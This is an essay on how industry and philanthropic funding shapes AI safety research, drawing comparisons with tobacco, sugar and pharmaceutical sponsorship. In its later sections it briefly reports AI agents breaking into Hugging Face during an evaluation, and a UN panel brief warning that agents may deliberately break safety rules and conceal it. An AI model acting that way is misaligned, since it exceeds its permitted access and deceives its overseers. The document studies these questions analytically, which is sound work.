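Only 20% of the papers showed any link to industry in a declaration of interests, an author's affiliation or the acknowledgements. Authors therefore disclosed fewer than half of the ties. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The companies' support went to a small group. For each author, the researchers added up the years in which each company had funded or collaborated with them. The average was 1.27 company-years and the maximum was 33, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. The share is this high partly because only about a fifth of authors had any ties. Even if the companies had divided their support equally among that fifth, the top 10% would have received nearly half. Government grants may also go mostly to a few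 prominent researchers, so the concentration alone is not enough to conclude that companies were selecting for favourable views.

Authors with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always had one. Some of these prominent researchers also judge other people's work. Editors with ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those ties appeared in the published articles. In 11% of the papers these editors handled, an author was a current or recent co-author of the editor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no such cases among editors without ties.

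They then estimated how many papers had no ties at any stage. They report that 194 of the 295 had a known tie through an author or editor. They assumed that each of the other papers had two reviewers and, since most reviewers are anonymous, that these had ties at the same rate as the reviewers who were named. They concluded that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere (interval 74% to 85%), so at most one in five was independent of industry. Calculating directly from these figures gives about 83%, which is within their interval.

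Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted conflicts of interest, not bias, although they describe the remaining fifth as free of industry influence. A professor who wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee three years ago has a disclosable tie even if her new paper is about Twitter. Collaboration of this kind was the most common tie. A paper with many authors is more likely to include someone with a tie. A reviewer with a Google grant may have recommended rejecting a paper that Google would have liked. The reviewers who agreed to be named may also differ from those who did not.

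The study probably also missed many ties. The researchers could check public records against CVs for editors, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The researchers also could not see unrestricted gifts, shares or most consulting work. But because the money is so concentrated, some of the missing ties may belong to people they had already counted.

The study's main limit is that its data can't distinguish industrial selection from other explanations. Companies may have chosen researchers whose interests already suited them, or their support may have changed what researchers studied. Either could explain why ties were more common in some topics than others. Researchers may have become prominent because of company data and money, or companies may have approached them because they were prominent. The same uncertainty applies to the finding that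 papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others.

The researchers did not release their data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders can't easily check the count. They disclose that one of them was senior personnel on a Meta grant, though he received no money from it, and that the university centre two of them belong to has received funding from Microsoft.

### Project Whitecoat and the AI companies' awards

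The tobacco industry's records show how a company picked its scientists, which outsiders can't see in the social media data. In 1988 Philip Morris explained its plans for Project Whitecoat to other cigarette makers in London, and a scientist from British American Tobacco took notes. Tobacco Tactics' web page about the project, *Influencing Science*, includes extracts from those notes.

Philip Morris wanted its European consultants to be scientists with no previous connection to tobacco companies. In each country it asked a couple of scientists to list candidates. These coordinators, or the company's lawyers, then asked the candidates whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They collected CVs and removed "anti-smokers" and people with "unsuitable backgrounds". The same approach was under way in the United States. In a 1988 document, the Tobacco Institute,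 the industry's lobbying body, counted 14 academic scientists working on second-hand smoke, eight of whom it had hired in the previous three months.

A filter like this may help explain why reviewers with tobacco ties so rarely concluded that passive smoking was harmful. But Philip Morris also planned to manage its recruits' work, with its own scientists deciding the general direction of research and lawyers removing sensitive subjects. By 1990 its law firm, Covington & Burling, claimed that one consultant was advising a committee of the House of Commons and another was an editor of *The Lancet*.

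Technology companies mostly choose researchers openly. According to the 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, and that list leaves out informal grants. Applicants for a Meta award know who is paying, whereas many Whitecoat recruits did not when they were first approached. Google's leaked plan to use "academic allies" is the closest counterpart to Whitecoat's purpose, but it concerned competition law.

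Openness does not prevent industrial selection, though, since a company can read a hundred public applications and fund the ten whose methods it prefers. It may do this unintentionally, because its staff will naturally find their own way of thinking about a problem more convincing. Selection can also follow past connections, as in Meta's project on the 2020 US election. The two academics who led it already had ties to Meta, and they could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier data-sharing project with the company.

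Fellowships may shift a field more than grants to established professors do. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, much of the long-term damage comes from newcomers, who learn the methods of the most productive researchers. A company that pays for a student's training, and perhaps supplies the supervisor, directly influences which methods the student learns. AI safety is a young field, so a few dozen fellows a year could make up a noticeable share of its next generation. These fellows might also bring skills and experience with advanced models that the field badly needs. Selecting people who use the company's preferred methods would do no harm if those methods were the most accurate ones.

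### What would show industrial selection in AI safety

A model will usually look safer to safety researchers who make each dangerous request only once than to those who keep trying. To show industrial selection, an investigator would need evidence that developers disproportionately fund researchers who already ask only once, and that these researchers then publish more and train more students than similar researchers without the funding. The investigator would also need an equivalent of CAST, such as records of how often real users get dangerous help from the model, to tell whether the developer had favoured the misleading method or the better one.

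The timing of a researcher's choice of method distinguishes selection from influence. The company selected researchers who used the convenient method before their first grant, as Morganroth did, but the money may have changed the minds of those who switched to it afterwards. An investigator could code each researcher's papers from the years before and after the grant, and compare them with papers by people who applied and were turned down. Cancelled funding would also be informative, especially if developers dropped researchers soon after an embarrassing finding, as drug companies dropped Winkle.

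The Abdallas, and Gnewuch and Ruas, counted company ties and funded papers in AI, but they did not record what methods researchers used before the money arrived, so their data can't show whether sponsors selected researchers for their methods. The 2026 social media study comes closer because it follows support to individual authors over many years, but it can't separate selection from influence and did not cover AI safety.

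An investigator could use public lists of award winners to compare their earlier papers with those of researchers of similar age and output. Unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison group, but the companies hold those lists. If the winners differed from the comparison group, a company could reply that the difference came from who applied, and only its own files could show whether that was true.

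## How sponsors steer which questions get asked

Sponsors can bias a field's choice of questions without peer reviewers noticing, because reviewers judge one paper at a time. They check whether its methods support its conclusions, and journals rarely ask them whether the field needed other studies more. A meta-analysis misses this bias too, because it pools answers to one question and can't include questions that nobody studied. Even the studies that exposed sponsorship bias in drug trials would miss it, since they compared company trials with independent trials of similar treatments.

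### What the tobacco council paid for

The historians Peter Galison and Robert Proctor discuss the Council for Tobacco Research in *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, where Proctor says most of its money went into basic virology, genetics, biochemistry and immunology. The council also paid for studies of inherited risk and of harm from radon, carpet fumes and workplace hazards. Its grant holders went on to win at least ten Nobel Prizes, and they could generally publish whatever they found. Proctor argues that the bias lay in the choice of problems, and that it is visible only in the grants as a whole and in the companies' secret papers, where they called the council a "front" and a "shield".

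Proctor calls most of this work distraction, but the grants served the companies in two ways. Distraction research, such as the studies of radon and carpet fumes, is sound research funded because it draws attention to causes of harm other than the sponsor's product. A paper on how viruses enter cells mostly doesn't fit that definition, because it gives nobody a reason to blame something else for lung cancer, but it did let the companies say they were still looking for answers.

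There is less evidence about what the council refused to fund. Proctor says its research had nothing to do with harm from tobacco, apart from a few exceptions he calls "leakage". Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* describes the council's forerunner as looking for other explanations of cancer instead of examining smoking. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling that the industry's lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", although she was describing the whole industry. McAllister testified that outside scientists rated the applications, but they could choose only among the applications they received, and a scientist who hoped to prove that cigarettes cause cancer had little reason to apply to cigarette makers.

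Some of the plainest distractions came from outside the council's grants. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) reports that the tobacco committee publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who often testified in court that asbestos, not smoking, had caused patients' lung disease, but it does not say that the committee paid for his research. One of the industry's hired experts on second-hand smoke published a paper that found that keeping pet birds was a bigger cancer risk, according to SourceWatch's *Tobacco's Secondhand Science of Smoke-Filled Rooms*. In the 1990s Philip Morris also cited studies that traced children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking, as *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* recounts.

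These are real causes of illness, but research on them can obscure how much illness each one causes. Galison points out that smoking causes about 90% of lung cancers, and that someone who lists twelve other causes can hide this without saying anything false. If scientists published a hundred correct papers on each of the thirteen causes, only about 8% of the papers would be about smoking.

### Coca-Cola and the logic of distraction

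Coca-Cola has funded and publicised research on how exercise affects weight and health. It paid for the Global Energy Balance Network, a research group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. O'Connor and Freeborn note that the company's scientific critics did not accuse the researchers of fraud or even poor work. The critics worried that good research on exercise would shift the blame for obesity from sugary drinks to inactive customers.

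It may seem odd that accurate research could mislead a careful reader. O'Connor and Freeborn explain how with a small probability model. A reader thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks are driving up obesity and, independently, a 40% chance that inactivity is. If neither is at work, obesity has a 10% chance of rising anyway. With one cause at work the chance is 80%, and with both it is 90%. Out of 1,000 possible cases, the reader should expect these:

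| What is driving obesity | Cases | Cases in which obesity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks only | 360 | 288 |
| Inactivity only | 160 | 128 |
| Both | 240 | 216 |
| Neither | 240 | 24 |

The reader then learns that obesity has risen, which leaves 656 cases. Drinks are a cause in 504 of them, so her belief that drinks are to blame rises to 77%. Next she reads convincing research showing that inactivity is a cause. That leaves 344 cases, with drinks a cause in 216, and her belief falls to 63%. Her reasoning is correct, but if drinks and inactivity are both causes, a true finding has moved her further from the truth about drinks. Equally good research on drinks would correct her, but Coca-Cola has little reason to pay for it.

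This effect depends on each cause making the other less necessary as an explanation, but some causes strengthen each other instead. By Proctor's rough figures, asbestos raises the risk of lung cancer fivefold, smoking also raises it fivefold, and the two together raise it fiftyfold. Suppose half of all people smoke, both among those who work with asbestos and among those who don't. Smokers would then outnumber non-smokers by five to one among lung cancer patients who never worked with asbestos, and by ten to one among those who did. Anyone who knew these figures would suspect cigarettes more, not less, on learning that a patient had worked with asbestos. The tobacco industry's asbestos story worked best on people who did not know how the two risks combined.

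A rival funder can also counteract a distraction by paying for research on the neglected question. The sugar industry funded research linking dietary fat to heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research linking sugar to it. Historians cited by O'Connor and Freeborn argue that the sugar industry backed mainstream scientists doing good work, and that there is little evidence its money changed their findings. Readers who saw both sets of studies would have heard about both causes. Distraction does more damage when no funder wants the neglected question answered.

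### How often sponsors tilt the agenda

Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney searched all fields for studies of how industry sponsorship affects the choice of research topics, and found 36. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour products, processes and activities they can sell, as Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* reported. Seven others analysed companies' internal documents, and ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

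The 19 comparisons mostly show an ordinary commercial preference. Fabbri gives the example of food companies that study single nutrients instead of whole diets because they can market products containing those nutrients. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, adds that drug companies fund research on treatments rather than on prevention, which would compete with those treatments. A company can leave prevention out of its research without trying to hide anything. The seven studies of internal documents are better evidence of motive because they describe industries reshaping whole fields to support their legal and policy positions.

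Fabbri and colleagues also counted the topics of research projects that the food industry had sponsored. About 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. We would expect this tilt if sponsors used research to distract from their products, but we can't tell how large it is without the same count for projects that industry did not fund.

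Researchers disagree about whether industry money has skewed universities' agendas as a whole. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites work on both sides and argues that most of it relies on case studies or on asking academics, who may not notice what shapes their own choices. Fabbri's ten surveys and interview studies have the same weakness.

### What AI companies and universities publish

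Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the closest measurement for AI in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, a category that includes bias, privacy and policy. Companies produced 383 of these and universities 795.

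The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and on testing models, mostly before release. Ethics and bias accounted for much more of the universities' citations than of the companies'. Overall, safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words related to high-stakes uses and risks after release. These words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table below gives their counts, which divide each paper among its authors' institutions. The percentages for single topics are calculated from those counts.

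| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
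| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All topics, as the researchers total them | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

Strauss and colleagues say that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but by the same standard universities neglect them almost as badly. At the universities' rate, companies would have published about 93 papers on these risks instead of 67. The differences between topics are more informative than the totals. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, but less than half as large a share to medicine and misinformation. The two groups' shares were level on persuasion and similar effects.

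The method can't support much finer conclusions. The search words listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients could be missing. The researchers used OpenAI's models to pick out the safety papers from titles and abstracts and to assign each one to a single category out of eight. Several papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear, were classed as alignment, so some of the companies' apparent concentration on alignment is research on how models treat the public.

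The study also had sponsors, the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation. None is an AI developer, but the study came from a group called the AI Disclosures Project and recommends that companies disclose more data. Its funders may have steered its question just as a company might have, but that is no reason to doubt its counts.

### Why companies publish so little on harms in use

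Companies may prefer studying technical problems they can fix to studying harms that call the product into question. The figures on accuracy fit this explanation. A developer that reduces its model's errors has a better product to sell, whereas a study showing that chatbots mislead patients might persuade hospitals not to buy one. The history of tobacco shows a risk of research on fixes. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the US National Cancer Institute invited cigarette makers around 1970 to help plan a less hazardous cigarette. The institute assumed that the companies wanted a safer product and knew things about cigarettes that it did not. O'Connor and Freeborn count "healthier" filtered cigarettes as a distraction because the filters did not prevent the harm. By their account, research on a fix misleads people only if the fix fails or if its benefits are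 still unclear when the company advertises them.

The best reply is that universities have no chatbot to sell and still published little on harms in use. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) suggest some reasons in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them academics, about what kept them from doing research on people. Lack of time came first, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. One researcher they interviewed had to abandon an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 a paper. Others had supervisors who discouraged research on people. Most of the sample came through one conference, but the obstacles are plausible, and they would push both companies and universities towards automated tests. They explain the low totals for both groups better than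 they explain why companies write so much more about accuracy than about medicine. Funders could also reduce one of these obstacles, the lack of money, if they wanted such studies.

Strauss and colleagues offer a more contentious explanation, that concern about future catastrophe distracts companies from present harm. They blame "x-risk" ideology (short for existential risk, such as human extinction) as well as commercial incentives. They say this ideology treats the model itself as the source of danger and overlooks the product that a company builds around it. However, none of their eight categories isolates research on catastrophe. Their definition of alignment covers both power-seeking models and making an ordinary chatbot helpful and harmless, so growth in alignment research is poor evidence that concern about catastrophe has come to dominate.

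The reasoning behind distraction research also weakens this explanation. Exercise research can make a reader less confident that soda causes obesity, because inactivity and soda are competing explanations of the same harm. Extinction and unfair hiring are different harms that AI could cause, and evidence for one gives no reason to doubt the other. O'Connor and Freeborn make the same point about a policy with two effects. Among Bo's respondents, researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on how severe the risks were, and rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks. They are a small group of specialists, so lawmakers and the public may judge the risks differently.

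Even if fear of catastrophe changes nobody's beliefs about present harm, it could still draw money and attention away from it. A legislature that spends its session on extinction risk may have no time left to regulate hiring software. To show this, critics would need evidence that one kind of work grew at the other's expense, such as a funder that closed a programme on bias to pay for one on catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues report that companies' attention to bias waned while their alignment work grew. That is compatible with such a shift in resources, but it doesn't show that concern about catastrophe caused the decline in attention to bias.

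Another possibility is a division of labour, in which companies study what only they can. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that data, computing power and skilled people have moved into private laboratories, and that universities find it increasingly hard to examine the leading models. Outsiders usually can't test a model while its developer is still training it. If companies do that work and universities study the effects on people, the field may cover both.

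The trouble with this defence is that companies also have the best data on what happens after release, including records of users' conversations and reports of things that went wrong. If companies specialised in what only they could study, we would expect them to lead research on harms in use, but they publish proportionately less on them than universities do. They may do this research without publishing it, because of privacy, competition or the risk of lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models after feedback from users, and they suggest that Google DeepMind may have cut back its publications on purpose. If companies are withholding this research, the problem is selective publication rather than a failure to study the harms, and a count of published papers can't distinguish the two.

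### Where a bad answer would put the blame

One way to tell whether safety funding is distraction research is to ask who would be at fault if the research found a problem. Findings about asbestos put the blame on another industry, and findings about exercise put it on Coca-Cola's customers. Social media companies have funded research like Coca-Cola's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Facebook study which argued that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation. They also say that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or facilitated research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. The 2026 social media study could not determine whether companies had steered researchers' topics in this way.

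Much AI safety research instead looks for dangers in the sponsor's own product. If a developer pays someone to test whether its model deceives its supervisors or explains how to make a weapon, a worrying result is evidence against that model. The tobacco equivalent would have been a grant to find out whether cigarettes cause cancer, and Proctor says such work reached the council's list only by leakage. By this test, such funding is nearly the opposite of distraction, although a developer may have its own reasons to welcome findings of danger.

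Other safety questions could shift the blame, depending on how researchers frame them. A study of how criminals use chatbots for fraud may leave readers blaming the criminals, much as gun lobbies emphasise mental illness, whereas readers would blame the company if the study measured how often its chatbot helps with fraud. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' published accounts of risk deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore the harm that ordinary commercial use can do. Similarly, when research asks why people trust chatbots too much, a company may prefer to study gullible users rather than its own design choices.

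Warnings about future AI attribute the danger to the technology the developer is building, but they may have little bearing on whether anyone should stop using its current product. Research on alignment methods does not assign blame, so the important test is whether the methods work when people use the product, a test that cigarette filters failed. Checking this requires research on harms in use, which neither companies nor universities do much of.

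An investigator could apply this test to all of a developer's grants by recording who would be blamed if each project found something bad. A list with fifty studies of fraudsters and none of harm to paying customers would resemble Coca-Cola's programme, even if all fifty were about a chatbot.

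## Who pays for AI safety research and who controls access to the models

Grants from any one developer make up a minority of the funding for AI safety research. Developers employ many of the field's researchers, governments run a few programmes, and most independent organisations rely on a small number of wealthy donors, some of whom own part of an AI company. Researchers need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, or records of how people use a released one, regardless of who funds them.

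### Company teams, grants and joint funds

Developers don't publish what they spend on their own safety teams, and they can change the amount at will. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

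Company researchers also need approval to publish. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. Most of their comments concerned how the work would look, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be cleared. He spoke anonymously and about one company, but his account fits Google's instruction to its researchers to "strike a positive tone". Universities offer more freedom but pay much less. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

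The companies' grants to outsiders are small by their standards. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, announced $10 million for outside safety research, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. Since late 2024 Anthropic has run a fellowship that gives early-career researchers a stipend, computing costs and mentors from its own staff, so the company chooses both the fellows and their mentors. Both companies also give researchers free model credits, but these seldom appear in a paper's acknowledgements.

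In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also contributed, as did two charitable foundations. The fund concentrated on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and on tests for dangerous capabilities. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a charitable fund objects that developers prefer safety work that suits their strengths and neglect other areas, such as the theory of alignment and research on small models. This charity was asking for donations to support the neglected work, so it had a reason to find a gap. Its description of the companies' preferences is still plausible, since a developer's staff will know most about the problems they meet in their own models.

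Companies and philanthropists also contribute to public programmes. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian government, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. In the United States, the National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe machine learning in 2023, in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A public body that selects the projects can prevent a company from choosing its favourites, even if the company supplies some of the money. But a company that contributes voluntarily can decline to fund the next round.

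### Donors who own part of the companies

Coefficient Giving is the best-known funder of independent AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Alexander Berger, its chief executive, expects it to direct about $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of the money goes to global health and farm animal welfare. Transformer counted more than $205 million for groups "navigating transformative AI" from January 2024 to late 2025, roughly an eighth of Coefficient's giving in those two years.

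That is still a lot for a small field. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers. The Council for Tobacco Research gave out an average of about $7 million a year, so this one grant equals about five years of the council's grants, before adjusting for inflation.

Other donors have closer ties to frontier developers. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work on AI. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees have pledged part of their shares.

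The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie of all, because it both owns shares in OpenAI and appoints the company's board. In October 2025 it owned 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged a large part of their shares to charity, but the two arrangements differ. At Anthropic, the pledges come from individuals, who could change their minds, whereas the foundation already owns its OpenAI shares.

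Tobacco had no close counterpart to these donors. The cigarette companies paid the council directly, and their executives sat on its board. When an Anthropic employee sells shares and gives the money to a safety group, the company has no say in the grant, but the donor can give more when the company is worth more. If the OpenAI Foundation still owns 26%, a rise in OpenAI's value from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion would lift the foundation's stake from $130 billion to $325 billion. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* notes that a private foundation would have to pay out 5% of its assets a year. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation's annual giving would rise from $6.5 billion to about $16 billion.

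A safety researcher who depends on a donor with shares in an AI company has an indirect interest in that company's success. But any single paper has only a tiny effect on the value of a trillion-dollar company, and so on the researcher's next grant. Donors' choice of whom to fund seems a likelier source of bias. People who invested in a frontier developer, or went to work for one, mostly think that building advanced AI can be reasonable if the builders are careful. If they fund researchers who agree, the field may produce many studies of how to build AI safely and few of whether to build it. Selling the shares would end the donor's financial interest but would not change these beliefs.

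Charities that fund medical research have also owned or controlled drug companies. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, owned all of the Wellcome drug company for half a century and sold its last large stake in 1995. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a major funder of medical research, still controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both have held far larger stakes than an Anthropic employee does, so they are more like the OpenAI Foundation.

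### The $40 billion forecast

In September 2026 Berger told Smith that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times the annual spending of the Gates Foundation. He was using an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, and spending the 5% minimum that US law requires of private foundations would come to $18.5 billion. Berger said nobody could predict how much of it would reach Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are "just a bunch of individuals". The forecast also has no figure for how much would go to AI safety.

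Of the two listings, only Anthropic's has happened. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company was worth about $1.5 trillion as trading began (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), and staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI had already gone public in June as part of his rocket company SpaceX, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been public for years.

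OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. It also cut the valuation it is seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would be worth $39 billion less at the lower valuation, and a 5% annual payout would shrink by about $2 billion, which is more than Coefficient gave in all of 2025.

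*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI models is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding depends on how much the leading AI companies are worth. This may come true, but it doesn't describe the field's funding so far. Redwood received its $36 million a year before Anthropic listed, and most of Coefficient's money comes from a Facebook fortune. That fortune isn't independent of the AI industry, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI, but it would survive a collapse in the value of Anthropic or OpenAI.

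If a serious accident frightened investors, AI shares would fall just when the public most needed independent researchers to explain what had gone wrong. A foundation that holds these shares can protect its grantees by selling them early or by promising money several years ahead.

### Paying for the companies' critics

Donors with AI wealth can credibly answer the charge that they buy silence by pointing out that they fund people who investigate the companies. In July 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. Redwood was one of the two main organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that Redwood and groups like it would not exist without philanthropy, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".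 Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which published an article about the field's insularity that describes the personal ties between Coefficient's staff and the researchers it funds.

The Council for Tobacco Research did not fund groups that investigated Philip Morris, so AI safety funding does differ from tobacco funding. But it matters which company a grantee investigates, because a donor who holds Anthropic shares loses nothing when the grantee embarrasses OpenAI. In medicine, company money had its largest measured effects when rival companies wanted opposite results. Berger denies that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", although Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. More convincing evidence of independence would be grants from Anthropic shareholders for research that harmed Anthropic, or for groups that want all the developers to stop.

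A dispute over a United Nations panel shows how hard it is to judge a funder's influence from the findings. On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly established, published its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warned that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it.

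Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. If those donors wanted to protect OpenAI, the brief did little to help them. But people who fund work on catastrophic risk presumably want others to take that risk seriously, and the brief would help with that. A report that criticizes a company can therefore be consistent with bias toward the donors' interests, just as a favorable one can. The ties are conflicts of interest, but they are not evidence of bias.

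According to Tech Policy Press, the panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The panel's preliminary report didn't say how much each gave or how the panel would manage its donors' influence and its members' interests. Governments created the panel without agreeing on detailed working rules, whereas the UN's climate panel has a plenary of member states that sets its policy on conflicts of interest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But governments also approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them more direct control over the text than most donors could expect.

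### Who chooses the projects

Lawyers had more power over tobacco research than they appear to have over AI grants. Industry lawyers chose the tobacco council's Special Projects, partly to produce evidence and witnesses for lawsuits. Drug companies choose trials to win approval for a drug or to help sell it. In AI, researchers usually choose what to study.

| Source of money | Who chooses | What guides the choice |
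|---|---|---|
| Tobacco council's ordinary grants | Outside scientists | Merit, among the applications received |
| Tobacco council's Special Projects | Industry lawyers | Lawsuits and public hearings |
| Drug company trials | Company staff | Regulators' requirements and marketing |
| AI company's own safety team | Research managers | The company's models and plans |
| AI company grants and fellowships | Company researchers, sometimes with outside reviewers | Research areas the company has set |
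| Philanthropies | Their own staff or invited advisers | The donors' view of which risks matter |

Letting researchers choose whom to fund prevents the crudest abuses, but a sincere researcher can still select people who think as she does. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. If 45 grantmakers directed $500 million a year, each would be responsible for about $11 million on average. Grantmakers judge applications and also look for people to found new organisations, so a mistaken idea that most of them shared could affect a large part of the field.

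Some researchers think this has already happened with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer. Hendrycks works on a rival approach, and students may have chosen the subject because they found it interesting. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work in late 2025, which suggests that at least one developer was willing to move away from a fashionable method. Testing the accusation would require comparing the growth of interpretability with that of similar subjects that the same grantmakers did not support.

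The funders' beliefs could also bias results towards finding danger. Researchers quoted by Transformer warn that a close-knit community worried about powerful AI may over-interpret its experiments as evidence of "rogue" behaviour. These philanthropies may be selecting researchers who expect harm, much as a tobacco company selected scientists who doubted it. Both would have the effects of industrial selection, although a philanthropy that fears AI isn't protecting a product.

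### Data that companies can withhold

In the 1950s anyone could buy a packet of cigarettes and test the smoke on mice without asking the manufacturer. Outsiders can likewise buy access to a released chatbot, although its developer can suspend the account of a researcher who breaks the terms of use. But outsiders can't buy access to a model still in training or to the logs of millions of people's chatbot conversations, even with a grant from a government or an independent foundation.

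Social media researchers have dealt with company control over access for longer. In the mid-2010s, most platforms gave researchers extensive data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that companies restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers widely used to follow posts, and X ended its affordable academic access. X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

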